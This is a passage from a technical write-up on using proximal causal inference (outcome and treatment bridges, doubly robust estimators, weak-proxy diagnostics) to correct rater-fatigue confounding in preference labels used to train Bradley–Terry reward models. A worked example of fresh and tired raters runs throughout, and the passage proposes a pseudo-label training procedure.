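Averaging the reward gaps (the log-odds) instead would avoid this problem, but an analyst would need to know how many raters were tired and how tired raters chose. The bridge equation determines the average probability without determining either. Under stronger conditions, such as those of Kuroki and Pearl, the analyst can recover both from the data. Otherwise, the developers would need reference groups for tired raters as well as fresh ones.

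If the target is the preference of fresh raters alone, there is only one state, so no averaging is needed. The reward gap is the log-odds of 0.55, or 0.20, and the Bradley–Terry model remains consistent as long as fresh raters follow it. This assumes that fresh raters agree with one another, since differences in taste would bring back the averaging problem.

Another approach models the log-odds from the start. Liu and colleagues do this for binary outcomes, using logistic regressions to estimate the treatment's effect on the log-odds at a fixed value of U. This effect is closer to what a reward model represents, but their basic version assumes it is the same in every hidden state. In the example, a large gap raises the log-odds by 0.20 for fresh raters and by 0.25 for tired ones, so the assumption is only approximately true.

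### Text as a treatment

The treatment in the example has two values, and every rater can see both. A real comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, and a dataset may contain each comparison only once. In that case, an analyst cannot solve the bridge equation separately for each comparison, because one label is not enough to estimate the averages on either side of the equation.

One solution is to study a summary of the text instead. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls the rule that produces such a summary a codebook function. A very simple example is the size of the length gap. But a summary this coarse changes which effect is being estimated. Pairs with a large gap may also differ in quality, which affects the label. If they do, and U represents only tiredness, the condition of no hidden confounding fails. Including quality in U would restore that condition,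 but completeness would then fail because catch pairs and time in the session carry no information about the quality of a particular response.

The 5-point effect in the example therefore measures the raters' response to length itself only if large-gap and small-gap pairs are otherwise alike.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, which arises when analysts control for detailed information about the text. They often represent a text by an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model that summarises the text's content. A detailed embedding predicts the treatment almost perfectly. If the treatment is length, texts with the same embedding have almost the same length, so analysts can't compare long and short texts that share an embedding, and positivity fails. A cruder embedding leaves some variation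 in length but may miss other features that affect the outcome.

To fix this, they remove the information about the treatment from the embedding before using it as a control. In simulations based on real texts, this gave better estimates than controlling for the full embedding. The method is designed for experiments that assign texts to people at random, so hidden differences between raters are not a concern.

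For a reward model, it makes more sense to treat the whole comparison as the treatment, A. Quality is then part of A instead of a hidden cause, and U can represent the rater state alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's condition that every combination of features can occur then has to hold within each rater state. For example, fresh raters must have judged both long technical answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones.

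Even then, the analyst cannot treat each combination of features as a separate category, because twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, far more than the number of comparisons in NVIDIA's dataset. The analyst also has to assume that similar comparisons have similar bridge functions, for example by fitting one model h(W, x, y, y') to all of them. For a new comparison, averaging this model over W would give the corrected preference, and the log-odds of that preference would give the reward gap.

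In *Supervised Learning Objectives for High-Dimensional Treatment Effects*, Dhawan, Paruthi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that whole texts can serve as treatments. They fine-tuned a language model to predict the average outcome of each text after adjusting for confounders, using a partly simulated dataset of 10,000 Amazon reviews that each appeared once. The model's predictions generalized to unseen reviews. They also averaged the predictions by length or sentiment to estimate the effects of those features, and the results matched or beat those from models trained for each feature separately.

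These results depend on the model being able to represent the true relation between text and outcome and learn it from the available examples. An assumption about how the model generalises replaces positivity for individual texts, and this assumption is hard to check for kinds of text that are rare in the data. Dhawan and colleagues also assume that the data record every confounder. Their experiments therefore support using whole texts as treatments, but do not test whether a bridge function can be learned over text when the rater's state is hidden.

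## Estimators and how to fit a reward model with them

In the example of fresh and tired raters, a few averages were enough to find the bridge function because every variable had two values. With continuous proxies and whole texts, analysts must estimate the bridge function by regression or machine learning. The estimators below come mostly from medical statistics and econometrics, but they can be adapted to reward models because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the label in a simple way.

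### Two-stage regression

The simplest estimator is two-stage least squares, which Liu and colleagues credit to Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues. It assumes that the label and the outcome-side proxy both depend on the hidden variable in a straight line:

E[L | A, Z, U] = β₀ + βA + γU

E[W | A, Z, U] = α₀ + αU.

Averaging both equations over U, given A and Z, replaces U with E[U | A, Z]. Nobody observes this quantity, but the second equation expresses it through E[W | A, Z], which the data do contain. Substituting gives

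E[L | A, Z] = constant + βA + (γ/α) · E[W | A, Z].

The analyst therefore runs two ordinary regressions:

1. Regress W on A and Z, and compute the fitted value of W for every comparison.
2. Regress L on A and that fitted value. The coefficient on A estimates β.

In the example, the first regression gives 0.139 + 0.109A + 0.214Z. The second gives 0.45 + 0.05A plus 0.5 times the fitted value, with the same coefficients as the bridge function h(W, A). The usual standard errors from the second regression are wrong because they don't account for sampling error in the first. Liu and colleagues derive correct standard errors, which their R package pci2s computes. They also suggest the bootstrap, which repeats both stages on resampled data. With preference labels, it would make sense to resample whole raters, since one rater's choices are correlated.

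A straight line fits a yes-or-no label badly when probabilities come close to 0 or 1. For that case, Liu and colleagues use logistic regressions, with one complication. If W helps to predict L among equally tired raters, then L helps to predict W by exactly the same odds ratio, so the first stage has to include the label:

1. Fit a logistic regression of W on A, Z and L.
2. For every comparison, predict the log-odds that W = 1 with L set to 1, whatever the real label was.
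3. Fit a logistic regression of L on A, this prediction and W.

The coefficient on A is then the change in log-odds at a fixed rater state. The method requires that, among comparisons where L and W are both 0, the spread of U around its average does not depend on A or Z. A hidden variable with only two values, such as fresh or tired, breaks this condition, so the estimate would be approximate in the running example.

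### Moment and minimax estimators

The bridge equation requires the error L − h(W, A) to average zero at every value of Z and A. Equivalently, its product with any function of Z and A must average zero. A moment estimator picks a few such functions, m(Z, A), and chooses the parameters of h so that

(1/n) Σᵢ (Lᵢ − h(Wᵢ, Aᵢ)) · m(Zᵢ, Aᵢ) = 0.

If h is linear in W and A, and the chosen functions are 1, Z and A, the result is the same as two-stage least squares. With more functions than parameters, no h satisfies every equation exactly, so the analyst minimises a weighted sum of squared violations.

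Ai and Shan let the number of functions grow with the sample size, and estimate the bridge and the treatment effect together. They prove that if the assumed form of h is right, their estimate is at least as precise in large samples as the locally efficient version of the doubly robust estimator described below. Adding functions eventually produces near-duplicates, which make the weights unstable, so they recommend discarding combinations that carry almost no independent information.

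Instead of fixing the functions in advance, an analyst can search for the ones that expose the worst errors. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls*, set this up as a game between the bridge h and a "critic" f(Z, A). The critic looks for a pattern in the bridge's errors, and the bridge changes to remove it:

minimise over h, maximise over f: E[f(Z, A) · (L − h(W, A))] − λE[f(Z, A)²].

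Without the last term, the critic could multiply any small violation by an enormous number. With that term, which Kallus and colleagues call a stabiliser, the critic's maximum is 1/(4λ) times the average squared violation of the bridge equation. The true bridge still minimises this, so the stabiliser adds no bias. A regulariser, by contrast, penalises complicated bridge functions, which makes the estimate less erratic but biases it, so analysts usually weaken it as the sample grows.

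The critic and the bridge can come from several classes of functions. With a linear critic, the method reduces to a moment estimator. Kernel methods build a function from similarities between data points, and *Minimax Kernel Machine Learning for a Class of Doubly Robust Functionals* (Ghassami, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact formula for the kernel solution. The formula uses matrices with one row and one column per observation. For the 40,476 comparisons in NVIDIA's dataset, one such matrix would have 1.6 billion entries and take up about 13 gigabytes. Neural networks avoid these matrices, but training them requires alternating gradient steps between the critic and the bridge, which are not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

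### The treatment bridge

Another way to remove confounding is to reweight the data. If developers could see who was tired, they could weight each large-gap comparison by 1/P(A = 1 | U), so that fresh raters, who rarely pick such pairs, count for more. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, showed that a function of the treatment-side proxy can stand in for this weight. This treatment bridge, q(Z, a), satisfies

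E[1(A = a) · q(Z, a) | W] = 1,

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for comparisons of kind a and 0 for the rest. The proxies have swapped roles, so W now has to vary enough with the hidden variable for the solution to be valid. Kallus and colleagues point out that the equation contains no probability of choosing a comparison, so the analyst does not have to model one first.

For large gaps, the comparisons after a passed and a failed catch pair give one equation each:

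0.204 · q(0, 1) + 0.239 · q(1, 1) = 1

0.157 · q(0, 1) + 0.477 · q(1, 1) = 1.

The solution is about 3.97 for early comparisons and 0.79 for late ones. Among fresh raters, who do 80% of their work early, the average weight is 3.33, or 1/0.30. Among tired raters it is 1.43, or 1/0.70. These are the weights that an analyst who could see the rater state would have used. The average preference is then

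E[L(a)] = E[1(A = a) · q(Z, a) · L],

which again gives 65% for large gaps.

Kallus and colleagues also prove that the analyst doesn't need completeness if both kinds of bridge exist for the hidden variable U itself. This condition can hold when completeness fails, because the proxies only have to capture the parts of U that affect the choice of comparison and the label. This result would not have helped with the tired and distressed raters described earlier, because no outcome bridge could match both groups.

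### The doubly robust combination

Cui and colleagues combined the two bridges in one estimator:

E[L(a)] = E[h(W, a) + 1(A = a) · q(Z, a) · (L − h(W, a))].

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome bridge's answer and corrects it using the weighted errors. It is doubly robust because it gives the right answer in large samples if either bridge is right.

To see why, consider raters in one state u. Write m for their true preference, h̄ for the average of the fitted outcome bridge, q̄ for the average weight on their comparisons of kind a, and p for the probability that they judge such a comparison. The first term contributes h̄. The correction contributes p·q̄·(m − h̄), because Z is independent of both L and W once A and U are fixed. Subtracting m from the total leaves an error of

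(h̄ − m) · (1 − p·q̄).

The bias is the average of this product over the rater states. The first factor is the outcome bridge's error, and the second is how far the weights are from correct, so the bias is zero if either factor is zero in every state.

The table applies this formula to large gaps, where the true preference is 65%. In the first row, neither bridge uses its proxy, so h is always 0.69, the recorded share, and q is always 2. In the other rows, both bridges are part of the way from these constants to the truth.

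| Remaining error in each bridge | Outcome bridge only | Treatment bridge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Half | 67.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| One tenth | 65.4% | 65.4% | 65.04% |

This matters in practice because flexible methods converge slowly. If the error in each bridge shrinks as n^(−0.3), the error of an estimate that uses only one bridge generally shrinks at the same rate. The product of the two bridges' errors shrinks as n^(−0.6), faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as n^(−0.5), so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. Ghassami and colleagues prove a version of this result that also accounts for how much information the proxies carry.

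Combining the two bridges does not reliably reduce error if both are badly wrong, and weights that are off by more than 100% can enlarge the outcome bridge's error. Combining them also doesn't help when the bridges and critics use the same linear functions, because Kallus and colleagues show that the three estimates are then identical.

In simulations by Ghassami and colleagues, the doubly robust estimator beat both single-bridge estimators at all three sample sizes (800, 1,600 and 3,200 observations). They also reanalysed records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. The estimated effect of the catheter on survival over 30 days was −1.76 days with the outcome bridge, −1.59 with the treatment bridge and −1.70 with the doubly robust estimator. This agreement suggests that neither bridge fits badly. But all three estimates use the same proxies, so they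 would share any error caused by an invalid proxy.

These estimates used cross-fitting. The analyst divides the data into five parts, fits both bridges on four, applies the bridges to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Without cross-fitting, a flexible bridge could partly memorise the labels it was fitted to, which would make the errors L − h too small and weaken the correction.

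### Doses and images as treatments

An inverse probability makes no sense as a weight when the treatment is a dose or an image, because any particular value has almost no chance of occurring. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio instead. Its treatment bridge has to average to p(a)/p(a | W), which compares how common a treatment is overall with how common it is at a given value of W. In the rater example, this halves the weights to 1.98 and 0.40, so they average 1 within each kind of comparison.

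Estimating that ratio directly would be difficult, so Bozkurt and colleagues use a loss that the ratio minimises. For a candidate function u(A, W), the loss is the average of u² over the real records minus twice the average of u when A and W come from different records. To fit the bridge, a neural network turns Z into a list of features, and a first regression predicts those features from A and W. The second stage then finds the combination of features that minimises the loss. The outcome bridge has a similar two-stage design. A final regression on held-out data relates the weighted errors to the treatment.

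The table shows some of their mean squared errors, where lower is better. The first four rows come from simulations designed to strain one bridge at a time.

| Test | Outcome bridge only | Treatment bridge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra hidden selection of treatments | 3.80 | 4.78 | 2.40 |
| Strong extra hidden selection | 9.69 | 27.39 | 8.91 |
| Accurate outcome-side proxy | 1.26 | 1.59 | 0.76 |
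| Noisy outcome-side proxy | 7.60 | 2.94 | 5.06 |
| Abortion and crime, 1,500 records (× 1,000) | 9.37 | 51.46 | 8.63 |
| Simulated demand, 2,000 records | 32.95 | 199.67 | 26.74 |
| Simulated demand, 20,000 records | 20.18 | 145.76 | 15.77 |

The combination always did better than the weakened bridge, but with a noisy outcome-side proxy it did worse than the treatment bridge alone. It had the lowest error in six of the eight main benchmark settings, and another neural method, based on the outcome bridge, had the lowest in the other two. Learned features helped a great deal. On the largest demand dataset, two doubly robust methods that used fixed kernels instead had errors of 80 and 209.

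The method also did well when the treatment was a 64-by-64-pixel image, the closest of these tests to text. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the method's error is limited by the smaller of the two bridges' errors in satisfying their own equations, plus the error of the final stage, but the theory does not guarantee that training finds a good solution. The treatment bridge's large errors on the benchmarks are a reason not to rely on weights alone.

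### A procedure for reward models

The rest of this section is an untested construction from the parts above. It starts from the Bradley–Terry loss. With Δ for the reward gap between the two responses, the loss on one label simplifies to

log(1 + e^Δ) − L·Δ.

The label L appears only once in the loss, multiplied by Δ, so the expected loss on a comparison depends only on the average label. Developers can therefore replace L with any number that has the right average. They can also keep L and weight the whole loss by q.

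The closest precedent is *Optimal Treatment Regimes for Proximal Causal Learning* (Shen and Cui, 2022), which trains rules for choosing between two medical treatments. It treats the choice as a classification problem and weights each patient's loss by either the outcome multiplied by q or the difference in h between the treatments. In six simulated scenarios, its rules led to better outcomes than two methods that assume no hidden confounding. *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the order of the steps. It fits the bridges on training folds, computes corrected quantities on held-out folds, and then trains a flexible model, a random forest, on a loss built from those quantities.

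For preference labels, with c for a comparison (x, y, y'), the procedure would be:

1. Choose the proxies and the target preference. For fatigue, Z could be the time since the rater's last break, and W the result of a catch pair shown just before the comparison.
2. Summarise each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, so that swapping the responses reverses every sign.
3. Divide the raters into five folds, keeping all of a rater's work in one fold.
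4. Fit h(W, c) and q(Z, c) on four folds, scaling q so that it averages 1 for each kind of comparison.
5. On the remaining fold, compute h̄(c), the average of h(W, c) over the catch-pair results of the whole dataset. Then form the pseudo-label L* = h̄(c) + q(Z, c) · (L − h(W, c)). Rotate the folds until every comparison has one.
6. Train the reward model to minimise the sum of log(1 + e^Δ) − L*·Δ.
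7. Test it on labels from comparisons that the platform assigned to raters at random.

The average in step 5 should use everyone's catch-pair results. The overall failure rate is 30%, so the estimate for large-gap pairs is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 65%. Giving each comparison the value of h for its own catch-pair result would put the confounding back. Raters of large-gap pairs failed 38% of their catch pairs, so those values would average 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.38, or 69%, the same as the recorded share. If the target is the preference of fresh raters, the developers would instead use the reference group's failure rate and rescale q to match.

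Step 2 affects how the rater state enters the model. When the platform randomises which response appears on the left, tired raters who like long answers choose left and right equally often. Tiredness then has no effect of its own on L and changes only the raters' response to length. A bridge that simply adds a term for W would miss this, so W has to multiply the features. Let s be +1 if the first response is longer and −1 if the second is. The bridge in the example becomes

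h = 0.5 + s · (−0.05 + 0.05A + 0.5W).

For the same reason, the critic or the moment functions must include Z multiplied by the features.

There are two simpler versions. Developers could train on h̄(c) alone, but the reward model would then only imitate the regression behind h and couldn't learn anything about the text that the features left out. Or they could keep the original labels and weight each comparison by q, but this method depends entirely on q, which was the less reliable bridge in Bozkurt and colleagues' benchmarks.

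Developers can fit q for text without modeling how likely a text is. By Bayes' rule, p(c)/p(c | W) equals P(W)/P(W | c), so they only need to know how often raters fail catch pairs before different kinds of comparison.

The test in step 7 has to use random assignment because ordinary held-out labels would favour the uncorrected model, as they do with length bias. The test set can be fairly small. Developers would need about 1,070 independent large-gap labels to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true share of 65% from the confounded 69% at the 5% significance level.

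### What can go wrong in practice

Pseudo-labels often fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example, an early large-gap comparison gets L* = 1.64 if the rater passed the catch pair and chose the longer response, and −1.33 if the rater failed it and chose the shorter one. At L* = 1.64 the loss falls without limit as Δ grows, so a reward model that can memorise single comparisons will push some scores towards infinity. Clipping each pseudo-label to the range would lower the large-gap average from 65% to 62%. It is safer to average the pseudo-labels of similar comparisons and clip only the averages, or to penalise large reward gaps.

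The weights can also become extreme. If fresh raters picked large gaps only 10% of the time and tired raters 90%, the scaled weights would be 6.5 for early comparisons and −0.9 for late ones. A negative weight rewards the model for predicting the label wrongly. Capping the weights stabilises training but reintroduces some of the confounding. Gao and colleagues fit a bridge to the probability of treatment itself rather than to its inverse, which avoids dividing by small numbers, though they still had to clip some quantities. Their method estimates a different average effect, which gives more weight to hidden states in which both treatments were reasonably likely. It matches the ordinary average only if the effect doesn't vary with those weights.

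Many datasets lack the rater identifiers and timestamps that this procedure needs. Without them, an analyst cannot work out how long someone had been labelling or which catch pair came just before a comparison. The analyst also cannot keep each rater in one fold, so a bridge could fit a rater's personal tastes from some labels and then appear to predict that rater's other labels well. Developers who want to use this procedure would have to set up this logging before they collect the labels.

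Using text embeddings can undo the correction. If an embedding has 4,096 numbers, a bridge that lets W change the effect of each one has 8,192 coefficients, or about one for every five comparisons in NVIDIA's dataset. The fit then needs strong regularisation, which may shrink the terms involving W towards zero. If those terms vanish, the bridge predicts the recorded share and its estimate goes from 65% back to 69%, even though the fit to the labels may look good.

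The bridge equation provides a check on h. For each broad kind of comparison, the errors L − h on held-out raters should average about zero both early and late in the session. A bridge stuck at 0.69 would fail this check because its errors on large-gap pairs would average −0.07 early and +0.04 late.

Developers may also care more about some comparisons than others, such as those between responses the trained policy is likely to produce. Garriga and colleagues prove that giving some data more weight when fitting a bridge doesn't change the ideal solution, provided every weight is positive. The weighting does change which errors remain when data are limited, the fit is regularised or the bridge has the wrong form, all of which are likely with text embeddings.

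## Weak proxies

A catch pair can meet every independence condition and still carry very little information about the rater. If tired raters fail it only slightly more often than fresh ones, each result is mostly chance, and statisticians call the proxy weak. The two-proxy correction divides by the strength of the link between the proxies, so when that link is weak, small sampling errors become large errors in the estimated preference.

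### The example with a weak catch pair

Suppose that fresh raters fail 28% of catch pairs and tired raters fail 32%, instead of 10% and 50%, and that the rest of the example stays the same. The overall failure rate is still 30%. For large length gaps, the bridge equations become

0.705 · h(0, 1) + 0.295 · h(1, 1) = 0.624

0.684 · h(0, 1) + 0.316 · h(1, 1) = 0.731.

The coefficients of the two equations are almost the same, but the right-hand sides differ by 0.107. Only extreme values of h can produce that difference: −0.85 after a passed catch pair and 4.15 after a failed one. The full bridge function is

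h(W, A) = −0.90 + 5W + 0.05A.

Averaged over a failure rate of 30%, it still gives 65% for large gaps and 60% for small ones, so the correction would work with unlimited data. But the slope on W has risen from 0.5 to 5, so an error of 0.01 in the failure rate now moves the corrected preference by 0.05 instead of 0.005. An error of 0.05 is as large as the true effect of the length gap.

The slope is also harder to estimate. It is the ratio of two differences between late and early comparisons, 0.107 in the labels and 0.0214 in the catch pairs. To get a standard error one-tenth the size of the catch-pair difference, developers would need about 93,000 labels in each large-gap group (early and late), compared with about 950 for the original catch pair. Because early large-gap pairs are only 19% of all comparisons, developers would need about 490,000 comparisons in total, 12 times as many as NVIDIA's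 dataset has. With a dataset of that size, NVIDIA's, the estimated effect of the length gap would have a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original catch pair.

A weak treatment-side proxy causes a different problem. Suppose the catch pairs work as well as before, but fresh raters do 48% of their work late in the session and tired raters do 52%. The true slope is still 0.5, but the analyst must estimate it by dividing a difference of 0.7 points in the labels by a difference of 1.3 points in the catch pairs. The treatment bridge is affected more. Its weights for large gaps change from 3.97 to 26 for early comparisons and from 0.79 to −21 for late ones.

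### A measure of proxy strength

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, define a measure that covers both cases. The analyst first chooses some basis functions of each proxy, such as a constant and the proxy itself, and builds the bridges from them. Within one kind of comparison a, the analyst then multiplies every function of Z by every function of W and averages the products:

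Σ_a = E[1(A = a) · b_Z(Z) · b_W(W)ᵀ].

The strength κ is the smallest singular value of this matrix, which is the shortest length the matrix can give a vector of length 1.

The outcome bridge's coefficients, θ, solve the equation Σ_a θ = γ_a, where each entry of γ_a is the average of the label times one function of Z. If κ is 0.01, some change of size 1 in the coefficients alters these averages by only 0.01, so a sampling error of 0.01 in the averages can move the coefficients by 1. In the worst direction, solving the equation divides the error by κ. The treatment bridge uses the transpose of the same matrix, so κ limits it too.

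If we code each proxy as −1 or 1 and add a constant, κ for large gaps is 0.096 with the original catch pair and 0.009 with the weak one. κ depends on the basis functions and their scale, so we should only compare values from the same basis.

### How weakness affects the bias

The bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the two bridges' errors, so the obvious way to bound it is to bound each error separately and multiply the bounds. Each error bound contains a factor of 1/κ, so with d basis functions and n observations, the bound on the bias scales as d/(nκ²).

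Wang, Huang and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which grows as d/(nκ). Roughly speaking, each bridge's error is some sampling noise multiplied by the inverse of Σ. The bias combines the two errors through Σ itself, so it has the form

noise · Σ⁻¹ · Σ · Σ⁻¹ · noise = noise · Σ⁻¹ · noise.

One inverse cancels, leaving one factor of 1/κ that is provably unavoidable in any general bound for these estimators. A further term covers any error from basis functions that cannot represent the true bridges exactly.

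This bias becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling error only if d/(κ√n) approaches zero as the data grow. If the number of basis functions is fixed, κ can shrink as the sample grows, but it must do so more slowly than 1/√n. In a dataset of NVIDIA's size, the ratio d/(κ√n) is about 0.10 for the original catch pair and 1.1 for the weak one. For a bridge with 8,192 coefficients over text embeddings, d/√n alone is 41.

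Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the bound in simulations with 3,200 observations. In the weakest setting, among people whose recorded covariates were both zero, the outcome-side proxy equalled 1 for about 63% in one hidden state and 42% in the other. Multiplied by √n, the median bias was 11.00, the new bound was 20.97, and the older bound was 571.75. Without that factor, the median bias was 0.19, so an estimated probability was off by 19 percentage points in the worst case across treatments, folds and outcome thresholds. The new bound is much closer to the actual error than the older one, but the estimate would still be of little use.

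The paper also constructs confidence bands for treatment effects across the whole distribution of an outcome. The target was for the bands to contain the true effects in 95% of runs. In 12 simulated settings, they did so in 99.8–100.0% of runs, compared with 68.4–89.2% for a baseline. The new bands are therefore conservative, and they were on average about 20% wider than ideal 95% bands.

These coverage results provide little evidence about weak proxies because the runs used fairly strong ones. The outcome-side proxy equaled 1 for about 85% of people in one state and 18% in the other. The baseline used the same estimated distribution and did worse because it also had to estimate a probability density, which a two-valued preference label does not require. Wang, Huang and colleagues leave to future work the case where κ is as small as the sampling error in the matrix. The weak catch pair is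 close to this case, since its κ of 0.009 is only about three times the standard error of a typical matrix entry in a dataset of NVIDIA's size.

### Combining many weak proxies

A labelling platform can record many weak proxies for tiredness, such as the time since the last break, the hour of the day and the number of days worked in a row. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (Wang, Chan and Ye, 2025) studies how to combine many weak treatment-side proxies with one outcome-side proxy. Its model assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Each treatment-side proxy then provides one equation, because the proxy should be uncorrelated with the error L − τA − sW at the true effect τ and slope s.

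The moment estimator described earlier, known more generally as the generalised method of moments (GMM), combines these equations by minimising a weighted sum of squared violations. If β stands for the candidate values, N for the sample size and M for the weights, the expected size of this sum is

(1 − 1/N) · ḡ(β)ᵀ M ḡ(β) + tr(M Ω(β)) / N.

Here ḡ(β) is the average violation of each equation in the population, and Ω(β) measures how much the violations vary between observations. The first term is smallest at the true values, but the second, which comes from noise, is usually smallest elsewhere. When the proxies are weak, the first term is nearly flat, so the second can move the estimate away from the true values.

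In the example with weak catch pairs, the error variance is about 5.5 at the true slope of 5, but only about 0.2 at a slope of zero. The noise term therefore favours slopes that are too small, which correct too little.

The continuous updating estimator removes this pull by recalculating the weights for each candidate β, with M equal to the inverse of Ω(β). The noise term is then the same for every candidate: the number of equations divided by N. Wang, Chan and Ye extend this estimator to models that also use machine learning to adjust for recorded covariates.

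They compared it with two-stage least squares on 1,000 simulated datasets of each size, all with a true effect of 3. In the table, the typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and spread. Coverage is the percentage of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Observations | Proxies | Typical error, two-stage | Typical error, continuous updating | Coverage, two-stage | Coverage, continuous updating |
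|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.27 | 1.29 | 82.6 | 94.6 |
| 2,000 | 26 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 84.6 | 94.3 |
| 5,000 | 33 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 88.5 | 94.8 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.087 | 0.078 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| 20,000 | 47 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 92.3 | 94.4 |

Two-stage least squares was biased upwards at every dataset size, by 0.186 with 1,000 observations and 0.023 with 20,000. Continuous updating had little bias from 2,000 observations on, but in the smallest datasets its estimates varied so widely that two-stage least squares usually came closer to the truth. The standard error that continuous updating reported there averaged 0.53, less than half the actual spread of its estimates. A developer who needs a single number from a small dataset may do better with two-stage least squares, even though its confidence intervals are too narrow.

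The theory requires the cube of the number of proxies to become small relative to N as N grows. This does not set a cut-off for any particular N, since the ratio was above 5 in every simulation. The proxies must also be informative enough together, so adding useless ones does not help. Developers have to defend the validity of each proxy. The hour of the day, for instance, might affect what people prefer other than by making them tired.

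More treatment-side proxies would only slightly offset the weakness of the catch pair. Even if the session records identified every tired rater perfectly, using them as Z would lower the standard error of the two-stage estimate by only about 14%, because the slope on W would still be 5. Repeating the catch pair five times before each comparison and averaging the results would halve the standard error in a dataset of NVIDIA's size, from 2.9 points to 1.4, if the results were independent given the rater's state. But raters would then judge five catch pairs for every useful label. Harder catch pairs might separate fresh from tired raters with fewer extra judgments, although it is also harder to be sure of their right answers.

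### Checking strength in the data

In two-stage regression, the analyst can check for a weak proxy by regressing W on A and Z. Liu and colleagues require the coefficient on Z to be non-zero, but in practice it also has to be large relative to its standard error. With one treatment-side proxy, the F-statistic is the squared ratio of the coefficient to its standard error.

Economists have long used this statistic to check instrumental variables. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) explains the common rule that F should exceed 10. For a single instrument, an expected F above 10 means that two-stage least squares has at most 10% of the bias of ordinary regression, and its 95% confidence intervals cover the true value at least 85% of the time. The rule carries over to proxies only by analogy, with W in the role of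 the confounded treatment. The expected F passes 10 at about 160 comparisons with the original catch pair and about 17,500 with the weak one. The earlier calculation used a standard error one-tenth the size of the difference, which corresponds to an F of 100.

Meng (2026), in *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, proves that the size of the reported standard error is not, on its own, evidence of a strong instrument, so a small standard error on the final estimate cannot replace this check. Meng also re-examines the CollegeDistance dataset, where adjusting for background variables with random forests had produced an estimate near zero with a small standard error. Regularised linear models gave results close to conventional two-stage least squares. Meng attributes the discrepancy to geographic leakage between folds and to misspecified adjustment models.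 Developers who adjust for text embeddings should therefore calculate F after the adjustment.

With several outcome-side proxies, separate F-statistics can be misleading. Catch pairs and response times might each have a high F because both respond to tiredness, without distinguishing tiredness from distress. The Cragg–Donald test, which Londschien describes as a multivariate version of the first-stage F-test, checks for this problem. The strength κ also reflects it, because κ measures the worst direction. But sampling noise almost always makes the estimated κ positive, even if the true value is zero, so an analyst must compare the estimate with its sampling error.

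### Confidence sets that allow for weakness

The Anderson–Rubin test avoids dividing by the weak link. For each candidate effect τ and slope s, the analyst computes L − τA − sW and tests whether the result is correlated with A or Z. At the true τ and s, this correlation is zero however weak the proxies are, so the test's false-alarm rate does not depend on their strength. The confidence set contains every τ for which at least one s passes the test. Londschien also describes versions for testing one coefficient at a time. Meng proves that the test remains valid with machine-learned adjustments and clustered observations, such as many labels from one rater. These results are for instruments, so applying them to proxies again relies on the proxy and instrument regressions having the same form.

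The drawback is that the confidence intervals can be very wide. With the weak catch pair and 5,000 comparisons, a 5% test of the slope alone would fail to rule out arbitrarily large slopes in about 64% of datasets. In those datasets, the effect of the length gap would have no useful limits either. A standard confidence interval from the same data would be finite, but its stated coverage would be unreliable.

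Using many proxies creates two further problems. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), which covers studies that use genetic variants as instruments, warns that Anderson–Rubin confidence sets can become needlessly wide when instruments far outnumber exposures. The sets can also look too precise. The test also checks whether all the equations can hold together, so a set may be narrow because hardly any value satisfies them all rather than because the data are informative.

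Analysts can also calculate bounds instead of a single estimate. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) does this for proxies that are too uninformative to satisfy completeness. Training a reward model requires one target for each comparison, so developers could not train on a range directly. They could still use the range to decide whether to correct a preference, for example by checking whether the uncorrected preference lies inside it.

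### Regularisation

A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the quantity that the analyst minimises. In the weakest setting of Wang, Huang and colleagues' simulations, it lowered the median error of the outcome bridge from 10.90 to 1.84 and of the treatment bridge from 22.09 to 5.68. It also lowered the median bias, which is multiplied by √n, from 247.61 to 11.00. Without that factor, the unpenalised bias is 4.4, which is impossible for a probability because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

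A weak proxy requires a steep slope, which the penalty also shrinks. With the same ±1 coding and a λ of 0.0001, the large-gap estimate stays at 65.1% for the original catch pair, even with unlimited data. For the weak pair it rises to 68.0%, three-quarters of the way back to the recorded share of 69%. A developer who finds that the correction barely changes the labels cannot tell whether there was little confounding or too much regularisation. Wang, Huang and colleagues do not yet have a method for choosing λ from the data.

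### When to leave the labels uncorrected

Huang and McCartan point out that weak proxies can inflate the variance so much that an ordinary estimate has a lower mean squared error, even when the proxies are valid and there is hidden confounding. In the example, adjusting for time in the session as an ordinary control variable gives an effect of 10.4 points, which is 5.4 points too high. With the weak catch pair, the two-proxy estimate has a lower mean squared error than this adjusted estimate only above about 11,500 comparisons. With the original catch pair, it has a lower mean squared error than ordinary adjustment for both proxies from about 300 comparisons. The real threshold for the weak pair is probably higher than 11,500, because that figure relies on a large-sample formula and the expected F at that size is only about 7. Weak proxies also magnify the effect of any violation of the independence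 conditions.

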